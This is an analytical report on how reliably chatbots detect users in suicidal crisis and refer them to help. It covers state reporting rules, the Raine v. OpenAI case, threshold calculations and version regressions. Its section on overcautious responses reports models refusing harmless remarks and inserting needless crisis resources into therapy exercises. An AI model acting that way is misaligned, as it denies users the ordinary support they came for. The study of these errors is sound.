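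| 91% of replies compliant, up from 77% | More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated graders | How often the graders are wrong |
| 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | 630 replies in difficult conversations | Psychiatrists and psychologists | The rate for either model |
| Over 95% reliability in long conversations | Test conversations chosen because failure was likely | Not stated | Number of conversations; definition of reliability |

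The 65 percent is a relative reduction, so it does not show how many replies still fall short. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, which makes 0.15 percent about 1.2 million people. If each of them received one relevant reply a week, a 65 percent reduction in the share of non-compliant replies, from 20 to 7 percent, would still leave 84,000 people a week with a non-compliant reply, while the same relative reduction from 2 to 0.7 percent would leave 8,400.

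The 91 percent is an absolute rate, but it comes from conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test do not represent average use, so neither a plaintiff nor OpenAI can cite the result as ChatGPT's overall failure or success rate. Compliance with the guidelines also differs from making a referral, because OpenAI rates replies on several safety conditions and a reply could include a hotline number and still fail. The post does not give the share of users in crisis who received a referral, which is the figure most relevant to the state laws.

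Clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on the share of replies they rejected, which OpenAI did not publish. If two clinicians each rejected half of the replies, 74 percent agreement would give a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If each rejected one in five, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.19.

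The prevalence estimate also depends on the quality of detection. A detection system with sensitivity s and specificity c flags this share of users when the true base rate is p:

share flagged = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

If OpenAI's 0.15 percent is the share of users its system flagged, the true rate could be higher or lower. It would be about 0.05 percent if the system caught every crisis but wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of other users, and 0.3 percent if it raised no false alarms but missed half of all crises. OpenAI does not publish its system's precision or recall. It says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a rise from one year to the next could reflect better detection rather than more distress.

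Anthropic described a self-harm classifier for its Claude app in a December 2025 post on user wellbeing. The classifier is a small model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or fiction centred on suicide. When it finds either, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The post could help show that an operator made reasonable efforts, but it does not give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so it is not evidence of how many users in crisis the classifier misses.

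The random sample in the Ash study comes closer to what a regulator would need, because readers know how many cases it included and who judged them, but only six were crises.

### Why a count of referrals cannot show reliability

The yearly count of referral notifications that California requires will be easy to collect, but it depends on several things that have little to do with reliability. If each flagged user receives one referral, the count is the number of users times the share flagged, as given by the formula above. It therefore rises with the number of users, the base rate, correct detections and false positives. The table starts from the earlier example of a million weekly users and changes one quantity at a time.

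| Situation | Referrals per week | Users in crisis missed |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 0.15%, sensitivity 95%, specificity 99% | 11,410 | 75 |
| Twice as many users | 22,820 | 150 |
| Base rate doubles to 0.3% | 12,820 | 150 |
| Sensitivity falls to 50% | 10,735 | 750 |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 2,424 | 75 |

When sensitivity falls to 50 percent, the system misses ten times as many people, but the count drops by only 6 percent, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation. When specificity improves, the count falls by 79 percent, although the system detects just as many crises. Someone who reads a high count as a sign of safety would wrongly conclude that the system had become much worse.

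Two systems can also issue the same number of referrals but differ greatly in quality. A system with 50 percent sensitivity and about 98.93 percent specificity would issue 11,410 referrals, the same number as the first system in the table.

California counts notifications, so 20 notifications to one user add as much to the total as one notification to each of 20 users. Some apps could print a hotline banner beneath every reply without detecting users in crisis at all. If each banner counts as a notification, an app that does this would report the highest number.

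### Colorado's draft reporting rule

Colorado's act also requires operators to report their referrals each year, but it lets the attorney general add metrics "necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of their safeguards. In June 2026, before drafting any rules, the state asked the public which metrics would be useful and which would be misleading (Colorado Department of Law, *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It filed draft rules on 11 August (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

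Rule 13.3 of the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, treats the count as something that needs explaining. Operators must supply the "information necessary to interpret that number", including:

- the total number of conversations in the same period
- the share of referrals that responded to actual suicidal ideation or self-harm risk, "as identified under an Evidence-Based Method"
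- a description of how the operator detects risk and responds to it
- a description of how it identifies, measures and addresses failures, including failures to detect
- a description of how it checks that the protocols stay reliable over time and after changes to the service
- the efficacy and reliability metrics it uses, with their values over time

The Department may also request underlying records or a demonstration to verify any part of the report, and the operator must comply within 30 days.

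The second item is a positive predictive value. Together with the referral count and the number of conversations, it gives a good estimate of specificity but not of sensitivity. Suppose an operator reports 10 million conversations, with at most one referral in each, and 20,000 referrals, of which 60 percent were warranted. Then 12,000 referrals were warranted and 8,000 were not. The table shows what this means for three possible numbers of missed crises.

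| Conversations with a missed crisis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 99.92% |
| 12,000 | 50% | 99.92% |
| 108,000 | 10% | 99.92% |

The reported figures would be identical in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the Department would need an estimate of the misses, which an operator could get by sampling unflagged conversations as described earlier. The draft does not require operators to make this estimate. An operator must explain how it measures missed cases and report the values of the metrics "it uses", so it must disclose its sensitivity only if it has calculated it. If it has not, it only has to describe what it does instead. Operators therefore have a reason not to calculate a figure that might embarrass them.

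The required percentage also gives operators an incentive to refer only users who state their intention outright, since doing so can raise the percentage. This would reduce needless referrals, but the system would miss more users in crisis who express themselves indirectly.

The percentage depends on who decides whether a referral was warranted. Unlike California's statute, the draft defines an evidence-based method, as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. The definition refers to a reporting provision of Colorado's act, so the act contains the "evidence-based" language that its official summary leaves out.

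The draft's examples of such methods are clinical tools, including the Columbia scale and item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. People answering item 9 report how often they have recently had thoughts of death or self-harm. When a chatbot user writes an ambiguous message instead, a reviewer has to infer the answer from the conversation. The research that validated the questionnaire does not show that this inference is accurate.

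Rule 13.3 also does not specify who applies the method. An operator might argue that its own classifier qualifies because researchers have tested it. If the operator then used that classifier to check the referrals the classifier had triggered, every referral would appear warranted. The percentage would be much more informative if clinicians judged a random sample of referrals without seeing the classifier's scores.

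The denominator is also uncertain, because the draft does not define "conversation". Suppose 10,000 people talk to a companion every day for a year, and the operator issues 500 referrals. If each person's continuous thread counts as one conversation, up to 5 percent of conversations include a referral. If each day counts as a new conversation, there are 3.65 million conversations and the figure is about 0.014 percent. Operators could publish either number for the same behaviour, so the Department would have to set a definition before comparing operators.

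The descriptions could still expose serious weaknesses. The draft suggests that operators describe any circumstances in which they detect a risk but provide no crisis resource and involve no human, and explain why. It also suggests covering the thresholds for human review, the treatment of ambiguous remarks and the response to risk that builds up over repeated interactions. Operators don't have to cover every example, but they must give enough detail for the Department to understand and evaluate each function.

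The first reporting period has a drafting problem, because operators must submit a report by 1 July 2027 "covering calendar year 2027", which will be only half over by then. The next report, due in July 2028, would also cover 2027.

### The comments and the interim draft

Industry and consumer groups both criticised simple self-reported numbers before the August draft. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, wrote that raw referral counts are unreliable and reward operators for making too many referrals. It asked for metrics that account for scale and context. The draft's denominator and accuracy figure partly meet that request.

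In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay object that the public has to rely on companies' own numbers, which companies may manipulate to make their chatbots look safer. They want reports to be public and as quantitative and consistent as possible. The August draft only partly meets this request, because each operator may choose its own metrics for missed cases.

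The two sides disagree more about publication. Colorado's act requires the Department to post data from the reports online. NetChoice wants detection techniques and red-team results kept confidential, arguing that they could help people evade the safeguards. That concern is strong for a list of trigger words or an exact threshold but much weaker for an error rate, because knowing that a system misses 10 percent of crises does not reveal which ones it misses. The Department could publish the error rates and keep the technical details confidential.

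The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) was more concerned about rules that demand certainty. It noted that indirect expressions of crisis are hard to detect reliably, and recommended rules that focus on reasonable, documented processes for identifying risk, and on testing and updating those processes. This matches the "reasonable efforts" reading of the statutes.

In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft's verification clause creates "ongoing audit exposure". He asked the Department to scale the duties to each operator's size and to allow reasonable time for verification requests. The draft already sorts operators into five tiers by monthly users, but the tiers do not change what an operator must report. Lighter duties for small operators would reduce reliability, because a small operator sees few crises and has to review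 a larger share of its conversations to estimate its sensitivity as well as a large one.

The Department responded to the first round of formal comments with an interim draft on 6 October. In a further comment, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the draft keeps the start date of 1 January 2027, although the Department said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses come into compliance. He objects that this statement does not bind the attorney general. The draft also raises the numbers of several August rules by one, so the annual report may now be Rule 14.

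The Department held its public hearing on 26 October. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups complained that the rules left little time for implementation and might conflict with existing laws. EPIC testified and submitted new comments with the same two partners. The final rules may therefore differ from the August text.

### Raine v. OpenAI

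Lawsuits can reveal details that summary reports leave out. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California state court. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. It also alleges that OpenAI had the means to intervene but never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

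In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help.

The parents' figures concern whether the system recognised danger, and OpenAI's figure concerns how it responded, so both accounts can be accurate. If they are, the system recognised danger and often responded to it, yet a user at severe risk continued the conversation for months. A test that checks only whether a referral appears would count many of those replies as successes.

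Dividing the 100 times ChatGPT advised seeking help by the 377 flagged messages does not give the share of flagged messages it responded to. Some of that advice may have followed messages that the system had not flagged, and one referral may have covered several flagged messages sent close together. Calculating a response rate would require reading the full conversations in order and matching each crisis expression with what followed.

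The confidence scores show why an operator's rule for acting on flags matters. A system that acted only on scores above 90 percent would have acted on 23 of the 377 messages, or 6 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, it would have acted on 181, or 48 percent. A system that also counted flags could have responded as they accumulated, even if each score was low. The escalation duties in Colorado and Georgia address this kind of pattern because they cover repeated crisis indicators, but neither state's law applied at the time of these events.

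Even if a court accepted every allegation, the case would not give a failure rate. The system's sensitivity for this one teenager cannot be calculated from the 377 flags, because they do not include any crisis messages the system missed. The case is even less informative about users in general, because people sue after something terrible has happened, not after a referral has worked. One documented failure among 1.2 million users a week is compatible with either a very low failure rate or a high one.

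An absence of lawsuits would not be good evidence that a chatbot is safe. A family may never see the conversations or know that a chatbot was involved, and many people who are harmed survive and do not sue.

A lawsuit like this is most useful as a detailed case report. It can identify a way safeguards may fail, and testers can then build test cases to find out how often that happens. Litigation can also bring out internal documents that operators do not publish. Records of how many users had similar patterns of flags, and how the system responded to them, would reveal far more about reliability than one user's history. A verdict alone would not show how reliable the system is, because the jury decides whether the company is liable for one death.

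### The privacy cost of looking for misses

Most of the evidence missing from these reports and cases is in conversations that no system flagged. To find missed crises there, reviewers have to read private messages, mostly from people who are not in crisis. In the earlier example, they would read about 13,000 people's conversations for each missed crisis they found if they sampled at random, and about 930 people's if they sampled by score. Sampling by score therefore protects privacy and saves clinicians' time, although the operator has to score every user's messages first.

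FPF suggests that lawmakers may need to decide which data operators may use to detect risk, how long they may keep it, and what limits apply once a system has identified a crisis. EPIC argues that public accountability need not conflict with privacy, citing California's reports, which exclude users' personal information. This is true of published totals, but verifying them is harder to do without intruding on privacy, because an auditor has to read at least part of a conversation to check whether a referral was warranted.

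Colorado's August draft has the same gap. The published figures must be aggregates without user identifiers, but the clause that lets the Department request underlying records includes no rules for handling conversations. Operators could remove names and contact details before review, but the events described in a long conversation may still identify someone. Giving reviewers only the flagged message would expose less, but they would often lack the context to interpret it.

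The draft's default settings for minors do not allow the service to retain information from earlier sessions or use their data for training. An exception lets operators keep data for the minimum period necessary to meet a legal or safety obligation, including safeguarding the minor. Without this exception, an operator would struggle to recognise repeated warning signs across sessions or investigate a missed crisis. The draft does not specify how long that period is.

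### Missing data on outcomes

Operators' records normally end with the chatbot's reply or the user's next message. An operator can log whether someone clicked a link to a crisis service, but not whether they called 988 from another phone or spoke to a parent. OpenAI's post reports how graders judged replies but gives no figures on what happened to users afterwards. Colorado's draft does not require such figures.

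Outcome data would be difficult to collect because the operator would have to identify users and link their chat accounts to health or death records. Many people use chatbots to keep what they discuss private, and some might stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if they expected their accounts to be linked to these records.

Even linked records would be easy to misread. Suppose 2 of 1,000 users who received a referral later harmed themselves, compared with 20 of 999,000 who did not. The rates are 0.2 percent and 0.002 percent, so self-harm is 100 times as common in the first group. But the system gives referrals to people who are already at high risk, so the difference would not show that referrals cause harm. To estimate the effect of referrals, researchers would have to compare users with similar risk who received different responses.

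The state laws generally require operators to make referrals, not to prove that those referrals prevent suicide. But without outcome data, regulators cannot tell how much protection a given detection rate provides. A system that detects 95 percent of crises but shows a message that users ignore may help fewer people than one that detects 80 percent and persuades many of those users to seek help.

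## Studies of overcautious responses and the choice of threshold

An overcautious response is a referral, refusal, interruption or alert that the user's situation did not call for. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, a system with 99 percent specificity produces almost 10,000 false positives a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each one harms the person who receives it and how much the correct responses help.

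### What users say about refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how people experience refusals, including replies that redirect the user elsewhere. They surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Survey participants rated refusal scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4, but opinions varied widely (standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.70). Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49). These averages are weak evidence of how people experience a typical refusal, because the scenarios came from news reports and Reddit posts, which are mostly about bad experiences, and only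 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves.

The interviews are more useful for showing how a chatbot can mishandle a harmless remark. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, said it was like losing a friend when the chatbot stopped talking to him, though he later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help. A woman with a disability avoided 988 because the service had once checked her location and because a call can lead to a police welfare check.

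There is little evidence that people disclose less after an overcautious response. One of the interviewed users switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to help. A professional said that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, the client may decide to tell her nothing more. These are accounts from a few people, and the professional was talking about human therapy and real crises, not false alarms. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show a hotline message to a random half of users who had written something harmless, then compare what the two halves disclosed over the following weeks. Neither Tang and colleagues' study nor the two surveys described next included such an experiment.

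### Whether referrals lead people to help

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had had mental-health concerns in the past year and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in that year. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1 percent of them, and 97.9 percent of those endorsed this behaviour. Elsewhere the paper reports outright endorsement of referrals and similar behaviours by 72 to 87 percent, so the 97.9 percent probably includes people who answered "it depends on the situation". Either way, few people objected to referrals in principle.

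Participants whose chatbots suggested professional help more often were not clearly more likely to contact a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, and the 95 percent interval of 0.66 to 1.86 includes both a useful benefit and a modest harm. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). The survey relied on memory and was conducted at a single point in time, so it cannot show that the suggestion caused the contact. People who have someone to turn to may also be more likely to get that suggestion.

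*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 53 people who had used AI during a mental-health crisis. More than half (52.8 percent) had never tried a helpline. Of the other 25, only three said they were often or always likely to use one. Because the sample included only people who had chosen to use AI in a crisis, it may underrepresent those who prefer helplines.

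Referrals might work better if chatbots asked why the user had not already sought help. In Nepal and colleagues' simulated refusals, only 2.0 percent of the 8,818 replies urging outside help included a question about barriers to getting it. Such barriers were common in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, where 62.4 percent had turned to AI partly to avoid burdening or worrying someone, and 21.3 percent were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that a hospital stay would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care, a problem that a phone number does not solve.

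### Tests on harmless messages

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make needless referrals during prolonged exposure therapy. In this treatment for trauma, patients recount a frightening memory in the present tense and stay with the distress until it becomes bearable. The researchers gave four models 250 turns from simulated sessions, and three other models judged each reply. When a patient in one scenario relived a car crash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient to take a slow breath and to contact emergency services or a crisis line if they could not keep themselves safe. A therapist following the protocol would have asked only for a distress rating.

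The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model had inserted crisis resources into an exercise where they did not belong.

| Model | Flagged cases | Approximate share of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 139 | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0.3% |

The shares are based on the assumption that each "case" is one judge's verdict, which fits the paper's other totals and gives about 750 verdicts per model. The large gap between models suggests that safety doesn't require needless referrals. But the judges agreed only moderately on crisis resources (kappa 0.51), and another model had classed 175 of the 250 turns as close to a crisis, so some of the referrals may have been defensible. The best model, Sonnet, also had trouble in cognitive therapy exercises, where its score for keeping safety messages from interfering with the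 task fell from 0.99 to 0.61 when the researchers made the scenarios more severe.

Users of companion chatbots also describe past events in the present tense, although these chatbots do not provide exposure therapy. Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency in 49 cases, and a user writing fiction could trigger the same error. Some systems respond to fiction by design. Anthropic's self-harm classifier flags fiction centred on suicide, so a novelist may see its crisis banner.

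Testing a filter on harmless messages reveals little about overcaution unless the messages are difficult to classify. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) introduced 900 crisis messages and 900 harmless ones about matters such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on how to classify them (kappa 0.99), which suggests that the set contains few borderline cases. A filter could classify all 900 harmless messages correctly and still wrongly flag a figure of speech such as "this commute is killing me".

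In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), a language model labelled social media posts for mental-health distress. Its false positives included awareness campaigns, remarks about public figures, support for other people, and figurative uses of words such as "depressing" and "panic". For suicidal thoughts, its main error was to miss short posts, indirect death wishes and ambiguous despair. An operator that raised its threshold to avoid flagging figurative speech could therefore miss more users who express suicidal thoughts in these ways.

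Graders can also penalise overreaction directly. Xiong and colleagues mark a reply down if it wrongly assumes a crisis, and give full marks to a relevant answer that does not overreact. A more demanding test would use matched pairs, in which the same phrase appears once as a joke or a line of fiction and once as an expression of crisis, because a system that relies on keywords would treat both alike.

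### From a question to a police visit

The least intrusive response is to ask a supportive question, such as whether the user is safe. The user can answer quickly, and the answer helps the system distinguish a figure of speech from a crisis. Several users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. Displaying a hotline is a little more intrusive because it implies a judgement about the user. Pausing the conversation takes away the support the user came for. Alerting a parent reveals private thoughts to someone the user did not choose to tell, and calling emergency services can lead to a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay.

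Schools already use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff, who may contact families or the police. If one in three alerts concerned a pupil in real danger, staff would receive two alerts about pupils in no danger for every correct one, and might contact those pupils' families or the police as well.

The predictive value in this invented case is 33 percent, much better than the 12 percent in the earlier example. A value that would be acceptable for a hotline message can be too low for an alert that brings in other people.

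### California's proposal for human review

The first version of a California bill, AB 1988, from February 2026, would have required operators to pause a conversation for 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated a crisis expression. Amendments of 14 April, shown in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026), replaced the fixed period with human review. After one "credible crisis expression", the chatbot would have had to refer the user to 988 and warn that another within 72 hours would suspend the conversation. If the user made another within that time, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange in context and decided what to do. The moderator could have ended the pause, suspended the account, or notified contacts or authorities.

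Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the bill's sponsor, argued that chatbots are not equipped to care for people in crisis and that timely human intervention can reduce the risk within minutes (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). The amended text set no deadline for the review, however, and did not require moderators to have clinical training. A user flagged at night might wait until morning with a hotline number on the screen but no conversation. Users also learn from the warning what will happen if they mention suicide again, which gives them a reason not to mention it.

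Requiring two flags would prevent many needless pauses. In the earlier example with errors counted per message, 9.5 percent of users not in crisis received at least one false flag in 100 messages. If they sent those messages within 72 hours, about 0.46 percent would receive at least two. The requirement would also miss more users in crisis. The chance of detecting at least two of five crisis messages is 91 percent, compared with 99 percent for at least one.

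Among a million users with the base rate in the earlier example, the rule would pause about 1,370 people in crisis and 4,630 others. Reviewing these cases at ten minutes each would take moderators about 1,000 hours. Because false flags cluster on certain users, the rule would probably screen out fewer false flags than calculated here.

The bill had little opposition in the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026) records that two policy committees approved it by 14 votes to 0 and 16 to 0. The only registered opponent, a broadband industry group, objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, not to the risk of false alarms. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where it had still not passed by 3 July. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) lists three committee hearings in June cancelled at the request of the bill's author, the last on 26 June.

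### The threshold rule

An operator has to decide how likely a crisis must be before the system responds. Let p be the probability that the user is in crisis, given what they have written. Let C_FP be the cost of responding to someone who is not in crisis, and C_FN the cost of failing to respond to someone who is. The expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not responding is p × C_FN. Responding is better when

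(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a user in crisis is 200 times as harmful as sending a needless hotline message, the threshold is a 1/201 probability of crisis, or about 0.5 percent. For users exactly at the threshold, 200 of every 201 messages would be needless, but under this rule the chatbot should still send them. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, the probability reaches 0.5 percent when what a user writes is only about 3.3 times as common among people in crisis as among others.

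The rule requires real probabilities, but a classifier's score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that half of the users with that score are in crisis. The operator therefore has to check the scores against cases judged by clinicians.

C_FN is also easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that the response would have prevented, not the whole harm of the crisis. If hotline messages prevent only a tenth as much harm as the operator assumed, the ratio falls from 200 to 20 and the threshold rises to 4.8 percent. The uncertain association between referrals and contact with professionals therefore matters for setting a threshold.

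The table applies the rule to the five responses. It uses the same invented penalties throughout, 1 for a needless hotline message and 200 for a miss.

| Response | Cost if needless | Respond when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive question | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Displayed hotline | 1 | 0.5% |
| Paused conversation | 10 | 4.8% |
| Alert to a parent | 50 | 20% |
| Call to emergency services | 200 | 50% |

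If all five responses shared a single threshold, the system would either call the police on thousands of people who are not in crisis or withhold a hotline number from people who need it. With graded responses, the system can ask a question when the evidence is weak and keep the intrusive steps for strong evidence.

The table compares each response with doing nothing. If the user can already see a hotline number, the operator should instead compare a pause with the hotline message. Suppose that a pause does 9 units more harm than the message when there is no crisis, and prevents 20 units more harm when there is one. The threshold for going from the hotline to a pause is then 9/29, or 31 percent, much higher than the 4.8 percent in the table.

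Current models adjust their responses to the severity of the risk to some extent. In the simulations by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots returned to the referral after a change of subject in 40.0 percent of conversations that began with a passive wish to die and in 68.4 percent of those that began with an intention to act. But every simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the study does not show how often these chatbots would refer someone who had not.

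### How many needless referrals are acceptable

People who would accept many needless referrals argue that a death is irreversible, while a hotline message takes seconds to read and the user can ignore it. Even users who resent a referral may later be glad of it, as the man near the crisis centre was. The professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues generally supported referring users to human care, reasoning that nobody can predict how a person in distress will interpret whatever else a chatbot says. One of them, however, compared a bare crisis number to the AI "hanging up" on the user. In the larger survey, by Varadarajan and colleagues, users rated the importance of crisis detection at 4.16 out of 5, above emotional warmth at 3.99.

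Those who worry more about driving people away can answer that the harm from a false positive continues after the user closes the message. Someone who learns that certain words bring a lecture or a suspension may avoid those words later, when the danger is real. In that survey, 16.3 percent of participants used AI as their only support, and 70 percent of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. People in this group who stopped using AI might not go to a therapist instead.

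The threshold rule can include this effect. Suppose that one needless referral in 100 leads the user to conceal a later crisis, which the system then misses. The harm assigned to a false positive rises from 1 to 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 3, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 1.5 percent. If the effect occurs in five needless referrals out of 100, the threshold is about 5 percent. Nobody has measured how often the effect occurs, so the two sides could agree on the value of a life and still choose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

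Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. The favourite reply acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. Opinion was divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last. The researchers then calculated how strongly each person preferred resources or a handoff over continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. People at the highest risk were therefore nearly indifferent on average, not opposed to referrals. The situation was hypothetical, and people don't always prefer what protects them. Still, the answers support a brief acknowledgement and a hotline number more than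 an immediate handoff for everyone.

### What a law that penalises only misses rewards

None of the state detection and referral clauses described earlier penalises a needless referral. An operator that weighs only its own costs will therefore use a different threshold from one that also considers the effects on its users. Suppose that a needless hotline message costs the operator one cent in lost use, and that each missed crisis costs it $1,000, the minimum an injured person can recover per violation in California. The operator's threshold would be 0.01/1,000.01, or 0.001 percent. This is far below the base rate of 0.15 percent, so the cheapest policy would be to show the hotline to everyone without trying to detect crises. Tang and colleagues warn that rules such as California's may encourage standardised replies that are easy to defend in court but barely tailored to the user's circumstances.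 They do not show that this has happened.

The incentive reverses if misses are rarely discovered. If only one miss in 10,000 leads to a $1,000 payment, the expected cost of a miss is ten cents, and the threshold for a hotline message rises to about 9 percent. The threshold for a pause that costs the operator a dollar in lost use would be 91 percent. The same law could therefore produce hotline banners under every reply and very few pauses, regardless of what users need.

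Testing for both missed crises and needless referrals would expose either practice. A system that refers everyone has a sensitivity of 100 percent, and only a test with harmless messages shows that its specificity is zero. Colorado's proposed figure, the share of referrals that are warranted, would reveal a high rate of needless referrals but not missed crises. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system wrongly refers fewer than 1 percent of harmless messages, a tester must try 299 of them without an error. To show this separately for figurative speech, fiction and talk about other people, the tester needs 299 messages of each kind. The tester should also report results separately for each type of response, because a 1 percent rate of needless police visits would be far more serious than the same rate of needless questions.

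Readers who know both error rates can choose between systems according to how bad they think each kind of error is. The earlier system misses 75 of 1,500 users in crisis and wrongly flags 9,985 other users, while a more sensitive one misses 30 and wrongly flags 29,955. The more sensitive system therefore prevents 45 misses but adds 19,970 false positives, or about 444 for each miss prevented. A reader should prefer it only if they think a miss is more than about 444 times as bad as a needless hotline message.

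## Retesting after a model update

A test result applies to one version of a chatbot, and developers replace versions often. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an October update on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). An operator that adopted each model would have had to retest its crisis detection four times in eleven weeks.

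### What changes a detector

Replacing the language model could change every judgement the chatbot makes about what a user means, because the new model has different weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, can matter as much. In Mock and colleagues' simulations, for example, an instruction about teenagers cut the overall failure rate by about two fifths. A new classifier or threshold changes which messages the system flags.

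Memory features change the input a model receives alongside the latest message. GPT-6 Astra can run with a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from separate conversations. If an operator changed how long it stored these signals, detection could change even if the model did not.

Sometimes the supplier updates the model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 without changing its name, so an operator that recorded only the name would not know which version it had tested.

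Sensitivity can also fall without any change to the system, because users change. Slang shifts, an app becomes popular with teenagers, or people learn to hint at things they used to say openly. In the earlier example of a system that is weaker on indirect expressions, doubling the share of indirect users from 10 to 20 percent lowers sensitivity from 95 to 91 percent (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.59).

An operator can separate the effect of a model update from the effect of changes in its users if it keeps the old version of the chatbot and the old test cases. It can measure the effect of the update by running both versions on the old cases. It can measure the effect of changes in users by running the old version on both the old cases and newly collected ones, provided that clinicians label both sets by the same rules.

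### How far safety scores move between versions

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 84 to 51 percent in three months. System cards now provide more relevant evidence. The table shows results from three that OpenAI published in 2026: *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May) and *GPT-5.6* (August). In each test, a simulated user held a long conversation about self-harm with the model, and the score is the share of the model's messages that broke no safety policy.

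| Model | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.5% | 84.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.0% | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | – | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | – | 90.1% |

The last two rows show a regression in a released product. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, the share of messages that broke policy tripled from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, a change OpenAI describes as statistically significant. On OpenAI's fixed self-harm conversations, where graders judge only the last reply, the score barely changed, from 93.7 to 93.4 percent. On a separate self-harm test for teenagers, it rose slightly. An operator that reran only its fixed cases would have missed the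 regression.

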